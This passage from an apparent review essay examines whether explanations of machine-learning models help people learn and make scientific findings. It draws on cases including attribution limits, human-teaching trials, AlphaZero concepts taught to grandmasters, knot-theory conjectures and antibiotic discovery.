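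A case with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose two networks forecast the height of the tide from air pressure alone. At the baseline pressure of 1,013 hectopascals, both forecast 400 centimetres. Today the pressure is 993, and both forecast 420. A complete method's shares must add up to the difference from the baseline forecast, and pressure is the only input, so its share must be +20 centimetres in both networks.

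The oceanographer might reasonably conclude that the forecast would rise if the pressure fell slightly further. The first network's forecast would, because it rises by one centimetre for every hectopascal the pressure falls. But the second network's forecast peaks at 425 centimetres at 998 hectopascals, then drops by one centimetre for every hectopascal the pressure falls below that. At 992 hectopascals, the first network forecasts 421 centimetres and the second 419.

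The attribution is the same for both networks, so she can't use it to tell which one she has. Suppose she answers "the forecast will rise" with some probability *p* whenever she sees a share of +20. She will be right about the first network with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*, so her average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as if she tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that for any rich enough class of models, including neural networks, no way of reading these attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing about how a model behaves near a given input.

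The theorems describe the worst case, so an attribution may still be informative about many actual networks. It is also correct by its own definition, since pressure accounts for the whole 20 centimetres. The mistake is to treat it as the answer to a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then testing the model directly. For example, the oceanographer could enter 992 and see what the model predicts.

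### From finding a mechanism to testing it

Since then, many researchers have turned to *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the parts of a network that produce its behaviour and work out what each part does. It is meant to give more detail than attribution, but it has run into some similar problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The same network's activity can be broken down in more than one way, so finding a set of sensible features doesn't show that they are the parts that produce the network's behaviour.

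Hu and colleagues compare the field with neuroscience, where researchers have spent decades learning what they can and can't infer from activity in a brain. They propose a rule about measurement and five further principles:

- Measurement: check how far a finding depends on the method that produced it.
- Level: treat it as a hypothesis that the mechanism lies in single units, in circuits or in patterns across many units.
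- Use: distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses.
- Role: distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Organisation: find out how the parts depend on one another.
- Stability: see which findings still hold in other networks and conditions, and reconsider the level if necessary.

The third and fourth principles make the idea of a faithful explanation more precise. A researcher might be able to read the state of the lamp from the internal activity of a tide network that uses only the gate. The network would then represent the lamp without relying on it. She could test this by erasing the information about the lamp and seeing whether the forecasts changed.

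Such an experiment still may not reveal what a part does. If researchers temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song suffers at once. If they permanently destroy the same region, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that the song depends on, making the silenced region look more essential than it is. Experiments on language models can produce the opposite error. When researchers disable one component, later components sometimes partly compensate, making the disabled component look less important than it is.

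The paper is most useful to the argument about science where it distinguishes discovering a mechanism in a network from discovering one in the world. The principles help with the first. They can contribute to the second by making a hypothesis precise enough to test, but testing it requires new data, experiments or measurements of the subject itself. Hu and colleagues base their principles on past mistakes in both fields and have not yet shown that researchers who follow them make more discoveries. They also don't say how much independent evidence is enough, and neither do Oh and Jin.

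The answer probably varies with how easily scientists can intervene. At the dam, two trials would be enough. Nobody can move a galaxy or give people a disease to see what follows, so researchers in those fields often have to look for places where a suspected cause and its stand-in happen not to vary together. For the X-ray networks, Oh and Jin suggest a ward where staff position every patient the same way, whether sick or healthy.

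## Whether people learn from machine explanations

A scientist may have an explanation that is faithful to a model, and good independent evidence that the explanation is also true of the world, and still learn nothing because she can't follow it. Since 2018 researchers have run several trials based on Michie's criterion, comparing people taught by a machine with people who studied only the examples. Most of the trials used puzzles and games with known answers, because experimenters can't score people on something nobody knows yet.

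### A rule people could use but not find

In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues reported the first evidence that a machine could meet Michie's criterion. Their software used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background facts. The concepts were relational, meaning that whether they apply depends on how several things are connected.

Suppose someone who has never heard the word "grandparent" sees a list of who is whose parent, along with some pairs of people marked "yes" or "no". To find the rule, she has to notice that someone outside each "yes" pair connects the two people in it. But once she reads "*X* is a grandparent of *Z* if *X* is a parent of some *Y*, and *Y* is a parent of *Z*", she can apply it immediately.

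The participants could not work out the definition from examples, but they could correctly apply the one the machine had learned. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once someone states them, and thought this could matter for teaching. Scientists hope to get this kind of concept from a model. In this experiment, though, the definition was short, and the experimenters already knew it was right.

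### When an explanation is too much to take in

In the next trials, Ai and colleagues first taught noughts and crosses to undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers, and found no consistent effect. They think that the adults already played too well to improve much, and that the pupils were overwhelmed.

For their 2020 paper, they disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set matches a row, column or diagonal in noughts and crosses, but few people notice this.

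A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. To win in two, for example, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is a winning set that needs only one more territory, so the opponent can block one pair but not both. To win in three, the player first makes a single pair, chosen so that once the opponent has been forced to block it, the player can create two pairs in one move. This strategy takes seven clauses to write out in full.

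The main comparison was between two randomly assigned groups of 29 online workers whose first scores were close to average. Everyone answered fifteen questions, trained on nine positions by choosing between two moves and seeing which was right, then answered fifteen more questions. One group also saw explanations, in words and pictures based on the program's rules, of why the right move worked and the wrong one failed.

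The explanations made no difference to scores on questions about winning in one move. The group that saw them did better than the group that didn't on questions about winning in two moves (*p* = 0.028). The two groups started level on questions about winning in three moves, but the scores of those who saw the explanations fell afterwards (*p* = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues account for these results with the cognitive window, which has two limits. The first concerns how many possible sets of rules a learner would have to search through to arrive at the right one. Suppose there are *m* templates for a rule, each with a conclusion and at most *j* conditions, and *p* terms to fill the slots. One rule can then take up to *m* × *p*^(1+*j*) forms. If everyone in a group can take in at most *n* rules, the limit for that group is

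*B = mⁿ p^((1+j)n)*

For the Island Game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each rule can take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms. Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could manage two rules and a small group of university students could manage four, which gives limits of 32² = 1,024 and 32⁴ = 1,048,576 possibilities. The seven clauses for winning in three moves correspond to 32⁷, or about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues predict that an explanation beyond the limit will do harm, because people will remember only part of it and act on that part.

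The second limit concerns the effort of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues measure this effort by counting the symbols in everything a person has to keep in mind. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. Checking a move takes 34: 12 to ask what can follow the present board, 21 to state the answer with both boards in it, and 1 for "yes". They predict that an explanation will not help unless using it takes fewer symbols than working the task out from the basic rules. The rule for winning in two moves takes fewer because the player can count pairs instead of imagining every reply. The rule for winning in one move does not reduce the number, since the player still has to look for a move that completes a set.

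The window fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from the same experiment, using some participants' written descriptions of their strategies. A stronger test would be to set the limits first and then predict which explanations will do harm. The trial with university students adds little evidence because it ended up comparing seven people with two.

The written descriptions also suggest that few people gained knowledge they could state. A separate group of 30 online workers described how they had chosen some of their moves. For wins in two moves, only 2 of the 37 descriptions from people who had seen explanations were of high quality, as was 1 of the 33 from people who had not. Nobody described the strategy for winning in three moves well. People whose descriptions covered more of the strategy did tend to choose better moves. But even after reading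 a clear statement of the rule for winning in two, most of the online workers could not have explained it to someone else, an ability Hills counts as part of understanding.

### Teaching the parts in order

If a long explanation overwhelms people, a teacher can break it up. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a common computer method for sorting things by repeatedly merging short sorted rows into longer ones. The participants, online workers with no background in programming, compared objects two at a time on a picture of a balance scale.

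Some participants learned to merge two ordered rows before they learned to sort a jumbled one, while others learned to sort first. Within each of these groups, some saw an explanation of merging based on rules that a program had learned, and others saw only examples. Nobody got an explanation of sorting. The experimenters scored each answer with Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)*

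where *n* is the number of objects and *d* is how far each one is from its proper place. Someone who arranged six weights as 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 would have one weight three places out and three weights one place out, so Σ*d*² is 12 and the score is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. A simple count of correct positions would give only two out of six, although the person had nearly sorted the row.

Ai and colleagues found that people sorted better if they had learned merging first, and that some rediscovered efficient ways of sorting by dividing the problem into parts. Those who had also seen the explanation of merging adapted their strategies and performed better. Nobody had explained sorting to them, so the result suggests that a short explanation of one part of a problem can help people work out the rest. The oceanographer might do better to ask why a single bulge of water forms under the moon before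 asking why there are two.

### Explanations that language models preferred

In both the Island Game and the sorting trial, people wrote the templates that turned the program's rules into ordinary language. This takes an expert's time for every new subject, so it would be useful if language models could do it. In the 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues built a chain of models to do this. Two models described what each learned rule did, a third combined their descriptions into an explanation, and three models scored it.

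The judges preferred these explanations to the templates from the earlier trials, even though the templates had taught people successfully. The judges also gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, which is a serious mistake in a lesson about finding faults in circuits. Ai and colleagues therefore reviewed the top quarter themselves and chose technically correct explanations.

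The task was to choose the first test to run on a faulty system. A good test splits the possible locations of the fault as evenly as possible, whatever its result. If a fraction *p* of the locations would remain after one result and 1 − *p* after the other, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single location from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. The experimenters scored each choice this way and scaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1.

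The study recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 studied the circuits without explanations, 62 also read explanations from the models, and 42 read short explanations that experts had written. Everyone saw feedback on their answers during training. They then answered five questions each about circuits, blocked pipes and ordered lists.

The main tests, which Ai and colleagues preregistered, found no significant difference between the groups on circuits (*p* = 0.32), pipes (*p* = 0.85) or lists (*p* = 0.41). So neither the models' explanations nor the experts' had a detectable effect on people in general. But a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. With groups of 40 and 62, the standard error of the difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the trial would miss a true gain of a third of a standard deviation more often than it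 would detect one.

Ai and colleagues then divided the participants by how well they did on their first trial. Among the 56 who started stronger, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who studied alone (*p* = 0.046 after correction, a large difference of about one standard deviation). They also did better than those given the models' explanations, who did no better than those who studied alone. Similar patterns appeared in the other two subjects, but only after the experimenters divided the participants again by reading time and, for the pipes, looked only at difficult questions.

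Ai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory, and the evidence is weak. Dividing 144 people in enough ways will probably produce a group that seems to have benefited, and the 56 who started out stronger were split into groups averaging fewer than twenty. But the suggested explanation is plausible. The experts wrote a few sentences about the central rule, while the models wrote longer, better organised text that may have taken readers more effort than it saved. The models were DeepSeek R1 and others from early 2025, so newer ones might write better lessons, though judges that reward length and detail would still be a poor way to test this.

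### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In all these trials, the machine taught things people already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people something new. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers, who included Been Kim, looked inside it for concepts that human players lack.

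AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and to estimate who is winning. It then searches through possible continuations and settles on the best line of play it can find. The researchers compared each chosen line with lines that the search had considered and rejected. At every step they recorded the network's internal activity, a list of thousands of numbers, and looked for a set of weights *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

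*v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻*

Here *z*⁺ is the activity on the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activity on a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the activity consisted of three numbers, 5, 2 and 7 on the chosen line and 1, 2 and 9 on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would give 5 against 1 and meet the requirement, but (0, 0, 1) would give 7 against 9 and fail it. Comparing many steps and several rejected lines eliminates weights that fit one position by accident. A set of weights that passes is a candidate concept, something the network represents more strongly when the plan is good. The researchers also ran the search with the inequality reversed, to find things that a good plan avoids.

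Schut and colleagues looked for complex ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. Most of the candidate ideas were still useless or already familiar, and they used two filters to remove these.

The first was whether another network could learn the concept. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned much faster from the positions that illustrated the concept, so the improvement did not come just from exposure to a stronger player.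 This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in the network's activity, first on AlphaZero's own games and then on games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was closer for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters. The test compares only how one network represents two collections of games, so a concept can pass even if some human player has thought of it.

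The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported change |
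|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6% |

The changes are in percentage points. The fourth player's final score is probably a misprint for 7 of 16. That score would fit the reported change and the figures of 38 and 44 per cent in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

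All four players improved, and their combined correct answers rose from 13 to 24. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The total gain was 11 despite two declines, so the eight improved concepts must have contributed a gain of at least 13 puzzles. Even if those gains were as equal as possible, the usual formula would give a standard error across the concepts of about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, so it is still unlikely to be luck alone, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

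The study also had no control group of players. The researchers trained the student network on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may only have learned to look for strange moves because these puzzles had strange answers. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level already routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. That makes the second explanation less likely, but giving random positions to a few more grandmasters would have tested it. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

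Schut and colleagues did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were, and doubt that they could have done so without oversimplifying, since existing words would suggest existing ideas. They describe one concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and connect others to familiar ideas, such as control of space, by measuring how often the two occur together.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. Several moves later, White can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

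So people could follow each plan but not say what the plans had in common, much like the physics students in Kuhn's example. If the grandmasters did acquire the concepts, they did so by studying solved examples, and it is debatable whether anyone gave them an explanation. This is a drawback for scientists, because colleagues can't examine or criticise a concept that nobody can state. But it also suggests that an expert can sometimes learn from a model before anyone can describe what it does.

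### Feeling that one understands

Outside an experiment, a scientist usually has to judge for herself whether she has understood an explanation, and people are poor judges of this. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. People's ratings fell after they tried to write an explanation, and fell again after they were asked a pointed question about the mechanism.

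Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much stronger for devices than for stories or for procedures such as baking a cake. They suggested that people can see some of a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They pointed out that people seldom have to explain a mechanism aloud, so they rarely discover what they don't know. Doshi-Velez and Kim took the idea that explanations reveal gaps from Keil and his colleagues. In this experiment, people discovered the gaps by giving an explanation, and someone who only reads one may miss them.

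In a 2021 study, Michael Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion in people who read explanations of a machine-learning model's individual predictions. These readers thought they understood the model, but became less confident after the researchers tested them on how it behaved. The illusion may arise even when people don't see an explanation. In a 2016 study, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about invented natural phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher if they heard that scientists had already explained the phenomenon.

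The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett applied this research to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They fear a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less". They warn that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand more than they do, may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, and may treat a model as objective when it reflects its data and its makers. If many laboratories adopt the same tools, fewer scientists will work differently enough to notice these mistakes.

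Their paper argues from earlier psychology and does not measure what has happened in laboratories. In the closest large experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4, and some with a version that withheld answers and gave hints their teachers had designed. Pupils with the ordinary assistant solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than those with books, and pupils with the hints solved 127 per cent more.

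Then everyone took an exam without help. Pupils who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books, but they didn't think they had done any worse. Pupils who had received hints scored about the same as the books-only group but believed they had done better.

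## Cases in which explanations of models led to findings

The Turkish pupils were practising mathematics that their teachers already knew, and the grandmasters could compare their moves with AlphaZero's. Scientists looking for something new have no known answers to check against. In a few cases, though, researchers have started from an explanation of a model and reached a result that their colleagues accept, and their papers are detailed enough to show what the explanation contributed.

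### A relation between two measures of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Two loops are the same knot if you can move one into the shape of the other without cutting it. An *invariant* is a quantity that such moves leave unchanged. One invariant, the *signature*, is a whole number calculated by algebra. Others are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, that gives it a definite volume and other measurements. Nobody knew of a connection between this geometry and the signature.

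Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a relationship between a knot's signature and its geometry by training a neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots it had not seen before, the network gave the exact signature 78 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent, and it was never wrong by more than 2. These results suggested that the signature and the geometry were probably related.

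To see which measurements the network relied on, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each one would affect the network's error, and averaged the result over all the knots. Three measurements stood out. They then trained a new network on those three alone, and it did as well as the first. This was a sensible check, because attributions like this can mislead in the ways Bilodeau and colleagues described. If the attribution had missed an important measurement, the second network should have done worse.

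All three numbers describe a tube around the knot. If we cut the tube's surface open and lay it flat, it becomes a parallelogram. One side has length *λ* and runs once along the knot. The other side, *μ*, runs once around the tube. It usually leans, so it takes two numbers to describe, one for how far it leans and one for its height. The mathematicians on the team combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

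*slope = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²*

Here Re(*μ*) is the lean and |*μ*| is the length of the leaning side. A rectangle has a slope of zero. For the stevedore knot, *λ* is 3.93, the lean is 0.72 and the height is 1.02. The squared length of the leaning side is therefore 0.72² + 1.02², or 1.56, and the slope is 3.93 × 0.72 / 1.56, or about 1.8. The knot's signature is 0. A more complicated knot, 12a52, has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8. In both cases the slope is within three of twice the signature. Across the whole data set, a linear model using only the slope predicted the signature with 78 per cent accuracy, so it captured everything the original network had learned.

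The team conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature *σ* is never large compared with the volume:

*|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂*

where *c₁* and *c₂* are constants. Several large data sets supported this. The mathematicians then built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids in order to break the conjecture, and some of them did.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), which contains the proof, also shows why the conjecture is false. When three strands of a knot run in the same direction and are given *q* full twists, the slope is about −9*q* and the signature about −4*q* for large *q*, with errors that stay below a fixed size. Twice the signature is about −8*q*, so the gap between it and the slope grows by roughly one with every twist. But the volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so the conjecture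 fails for every choice of constants.

In ordinary knots, the slope and the signature are closely related, so examining another million of them would probably have shown nothing new. Someone had to know how to construct knots in which that relationship fails.

The corrected version includes the *injectivity radius*, which measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. Heavy twisting makes it very narrow somewhere, and this allows for a larger gap:

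*|2σ − slope| < c vol / inj³*

The injectivity radius was among the next most important measurements in the attribution, which may have helped the team think of it. They then proved the inequality for every hyperbolic knot. Their experiments suggest that *c* could be as small as 0.3.

The proof also explains why the relation holds, which the network did not. Every hyperbolic knot is the edge of a surface that is not too complicated and twists along the knot by almost exactly the natural slope. By an older theorem of Gordon and Litherland, the signature can be calculated from any surface with the knot as its edge. It equals half the twist, plus or minus an amount that depends on how complicated the surface is. Explaining the model identified three measurements, but the proof explains the relation using surfaces, which were not among the network's inputs.

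### How much the network contributed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks the journal article and the press exaggerated the role of AI. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them, which established that the signature was predictable and picked out the three measurements. People chose the original measurements, invented the slope, thought of the braids and wrote the proof. He adds that with a dozen inputs and nearly three million examples, conventional statistics would probably have worked as well as a neural network. He also points out that everyone involved had an incentive to emphasise the AI, because it made the project famous.

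Davis admits that he knows very little about knot theory, but his list of steps is hard to dispute. It counts against the need for deep learning, not the value of asking for an explanation. If the team had used a simpler statistical model, they would still have had to ask which measurements its predictions depended on, since nobody can work out what to think about next from an accuracy of 78 per cent. They also never had to trust the answer, because the theorem depends on its proof. A misleading attribution would have wasted their time without making them believe anything false.

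Other researchers also used the method. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) describes a wider search for correlations between invariants. It calls the inequality perhaps the most impressive result so far from using machine learning to understand knots.

### A conjecture about permutations

Davis thinks deep learning did much more in the second part of the same 2021 project, which concerned permutations, or reorderings of a list. Swapping two items in a permutation produces another one, and mathematicians draw an arrow from the first to the second if the swap puts more pairs of items out of order. All the permutations on the way from one to another, with the arrows between them, form a diagram called a *Bruhat interval*. Each such pair of permutations also has a *Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial*, which is important in the mathematical theory of symmetry. In the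 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the diagram's shape, without any labels, determines the polynomial (the *combinatorial invariance conjecture*). The diagrams can have hundreds of thousands of points, so it is hard to develop an intuition for them.

The researchers trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from unlabelled diagrams. Its accuracy ranged from 63 to 98 per cent, depending on the coefficient. Earlier research had suggested that a part of each diagram might be enough. When the researchers gave the network only that part, its accuracy rose to between 95.6 and 99 per cent.

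Davies and colleagues then took the 1 per cent of points to which the predictions were most sensitive and counted the kinds of swap represented by the arrows between them. Swaps involving the first or last item were unusually common, which the mathematicians had not expected. The network's input had not included the swap labels. The pattern led the mathematicians to a way of splitting any diagram into two parts, one of them a cube in several dimensions, and to a formula for calculating the polynomial from those parts.

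They proved that the formula works for one particular way of splitting each diagram. But a diagram can have many such splittings, and without the labels nobody could tell which one was right. They therefore conjectured that every splitting gives the right answer, which, if true, would settle the old conjecture for permutations. A computer check of about three million diagrams found no exception.

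Davis grants that simple statistics could not have replaced the network here. But the mathematicians had designed the network to resemble known methods of calculating the polynomials, and had chosen which versions of the diagrams to try. He wants to know how many versions failed, because that would show how much work the network saved.

The proposed route was still open in May 2026, when *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) called it very promising and proved a related conjecture for one class of splittings. In October, one of OpenAI's manuscripts claimed a proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture itself. Caselli and Marietti had already drafted *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026), a paper largely motivated by the conjecture. They added a remark that their approach was worth having "regardless of the eventual status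 of the claimed proof".

A month later, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, also described the proof as a claim and noted that a stronger conjecture remained unsettled. They proved part of the stronger conjecture with some help from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which suggested one theorem in the paper and its proof. In 2021 the mathematicians had to measure a network's sensitivities and work out what they might mean, but five years later some could read a model's suggestion as a statement and check the argument for it.

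### A class of antibiotics

Chemists have to test whether a molecule kills bacteria, because they can't prove it mathematically. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used explanations of neural networks to look for new structural classes of antibiotics. A structural class is a group of compounds that share a chemical core, such as the four-atom ring in penicillins. Finding a class is more useful than finding a single compound, because chemists can vary the rest of the molecule to make it safer or more effective.

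The researchers first tested in the laboratory whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and whether it harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results and used the networks to predict the same properties for 12,076,365 other compounds.

For compounds with promising predictions, the researchers searched for a *rationale*, a piece of the molecule that the networks score highly on its own. The search cuts a molecule down in many ways and keeps the smaller pieces that still score well. A rationale therefore explains the prediction. The researchers conjectured that rationales also reflected real chemistry, and that compounds with the same rationale would form a class of antibiotics.

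They tested 283 compounds, about one in every 43,000 they had made predictions for. The compounds that worked against *S. aureus* were disproportionately from the proposed classes. One class also worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. The bacteria did not readily become resistant to it, and it reduced skin and thigh infections in mice.

It is harder to say how much the rationales contributed to this. The networks' scores alone would have given the researchers a list of compounds to test. An earlier network that gave no explanations had led researchers to halicin, an antibiotic that looks very little like known ones, so people can find a new antibiotic by prediction and testing alone. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* contrasts the two discoveries and treats the move to explainable models as a sign that the field is maturing.

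The rationales added a way to group the compounds. To measure the value of this grouping, one would compare equally high-scoring compounds with and without a shared rationale. Suppose that 30 of 100 compounds with a shared rationale killed the bacteria. If 30 of 100 compounds without one also did, the rationales would not have helped in choosing what to test, although chemists might still find them useful for designing variants. If only 10 did, the rationales would have helped select compounds better than the scores alone.

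The rationale also did not show how the compounds kill bacteria. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is fairly strong evidence that they disrupt the *proton motive force*, a difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane that bacteria use for energy. A network trained on molecules and their effects receives no data about membranes, so biologists who knew how antibiotics can work and what to measure had to work this out. The team then shared its findings with Phare Bio, a non-profit that planned to examine the compounds' chemistry and possible medical use, while the laboratory went on to design further candidates.

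### Features in models of proteins and cells

Wong and colleagues trained their networks for one purpose and asked which part of each molecule mattered. More recently, researchers have searched inside large general models for anything a biologist might recognise. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews several of these attempts.

The more encouraging cases involve *protein language models*, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins much as ordinary language models learn from text. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to one called ESM-2 and found features that matched things biologists already knew, such as certain recurring structures and the sites where proteins bind to other molecules, though nobody had labelled these for the model.

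Matching a feature to a known category can lead to a discovery about proteins, though the match itself is not one, since biologists had to know the category to recognise it. Suppose a feature responds to 95 known binding sites and also to five stretches of protein that no database marks as such. The databases may be incomplete, or the feature may respond to something that merely resembles a binding site. A biologist can find out by testing whether anything binds there. The feature gives her five specific places to test, which is more than she would get from the model's ability to predict missing amino acids.

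A researcher should also check that the feature isn't an artifact of the method. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can produce different individual features, even when the broader patterns they find are stable.

Attempts with *single-cell models* have gone less well. These models, which include Geneformer and scGPT, learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Biologists would like to use them to discover which genes control others. According to Posner and colleagues, a systematic study of the connections inside such models found that they reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate others. Another study tested how well the models predict the effects of changing a gene's activity, and they did no better than much simpler methods.

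The second result is unsurprising given the first. If one gene switches on two others, those two are active together, like the lamp and the high water at the dam, so a model can predict the activity of one from the other. But if an experimenter disables one of the two, the other stays active.

Posner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models themselves, which often predict well without having learned the mechanism, as in the study of planetary orbits. No method of interpretation can recover a mechanism that the model hasn't learned. The researchers want to build models around reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some entities and a rule for how those entities change. Scientists could then combine a few mechanisms to explain many observations. Posner and colleagues argue for this approach but don't yet show that it produces discoveries.

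Their diagnosis fits the single-cell models well, but they go too far in claiming that explanatory structure can't simply be extracted after training and must be encouraged during it. The network that predicted signatures had certainly not learned about surfaces bounded by knots. It had learned a correlation, which was enough because the people who examined it knew how to look for exceptions and could prove the pattern that remained. Whether a model without the right mechanism is useful depends a good deal on how easily someone can test the ideas drawn from it.

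### Models built to find causes

Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, is more optimistic about models built for causal inference. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (Buijsman, 2023) starts from the view that explaining something means giving its causes and saying what would have happened if they had been different. Ordinary predictive models don't do this, but he argues that causal inference models can.

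In causal inference, researchers first draw a *causal graph*, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and then estimate how strong each effect is. Buijsman's example of the second stage is a study of chemical dispersants, which people spray on oil spills to help bacteria break down the oil.

Imagine that crews use more dispersant in warm water, and that oil also breaks down faster in warm water for other reasons. A simple comparison of spills will make the dispersant look better than it is. A technique called *double machine learning* deals with this by using two equations:

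*y = θT + g(X) + e₁*

*T = m(X) + e₂*

Here *y* is the percentage of oil broken down, *T* is the dose of dispersant, *X* is the temperature, and *θ* is the effect the researchers want to estimate. The function *g* describes how temperature affects breakdown, *m* describes how it affects dose, and *e₁* and *e₂* are variation from other causes. One model predicts the dose from the temperature, and another predicts the breakdown. The researchers then compare only the differences between the actual values and these predictions.

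| Spill | Dose | Expected dose | Oil broken down | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm water | 12 | 10 | 84% | 80% |
| Cold water | 4 | 5 | 38% | 40% |

In these invented figures, the warm spill received 2 more units of dispersant than expected, and 4 points more of its oil broke down than expected. The cold spill received 1 unit less than expected, and 2 points less broke down. Either spill gives an estimate of 2 points per unit of dispersant. Comparing the two spills directly would give 46 points for 8 extra units, or nearly 6 points per unit.

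The real study, by Cao and colleagues, found that dispersants sped up the breakdown of the oil by increasing the number and productivity of the bacteria. Dispersants helped in water with high salinity but were counterproductive at low salinity. Buijsman considers this a how-actually explanation that researchers reached thanks to machine learning.

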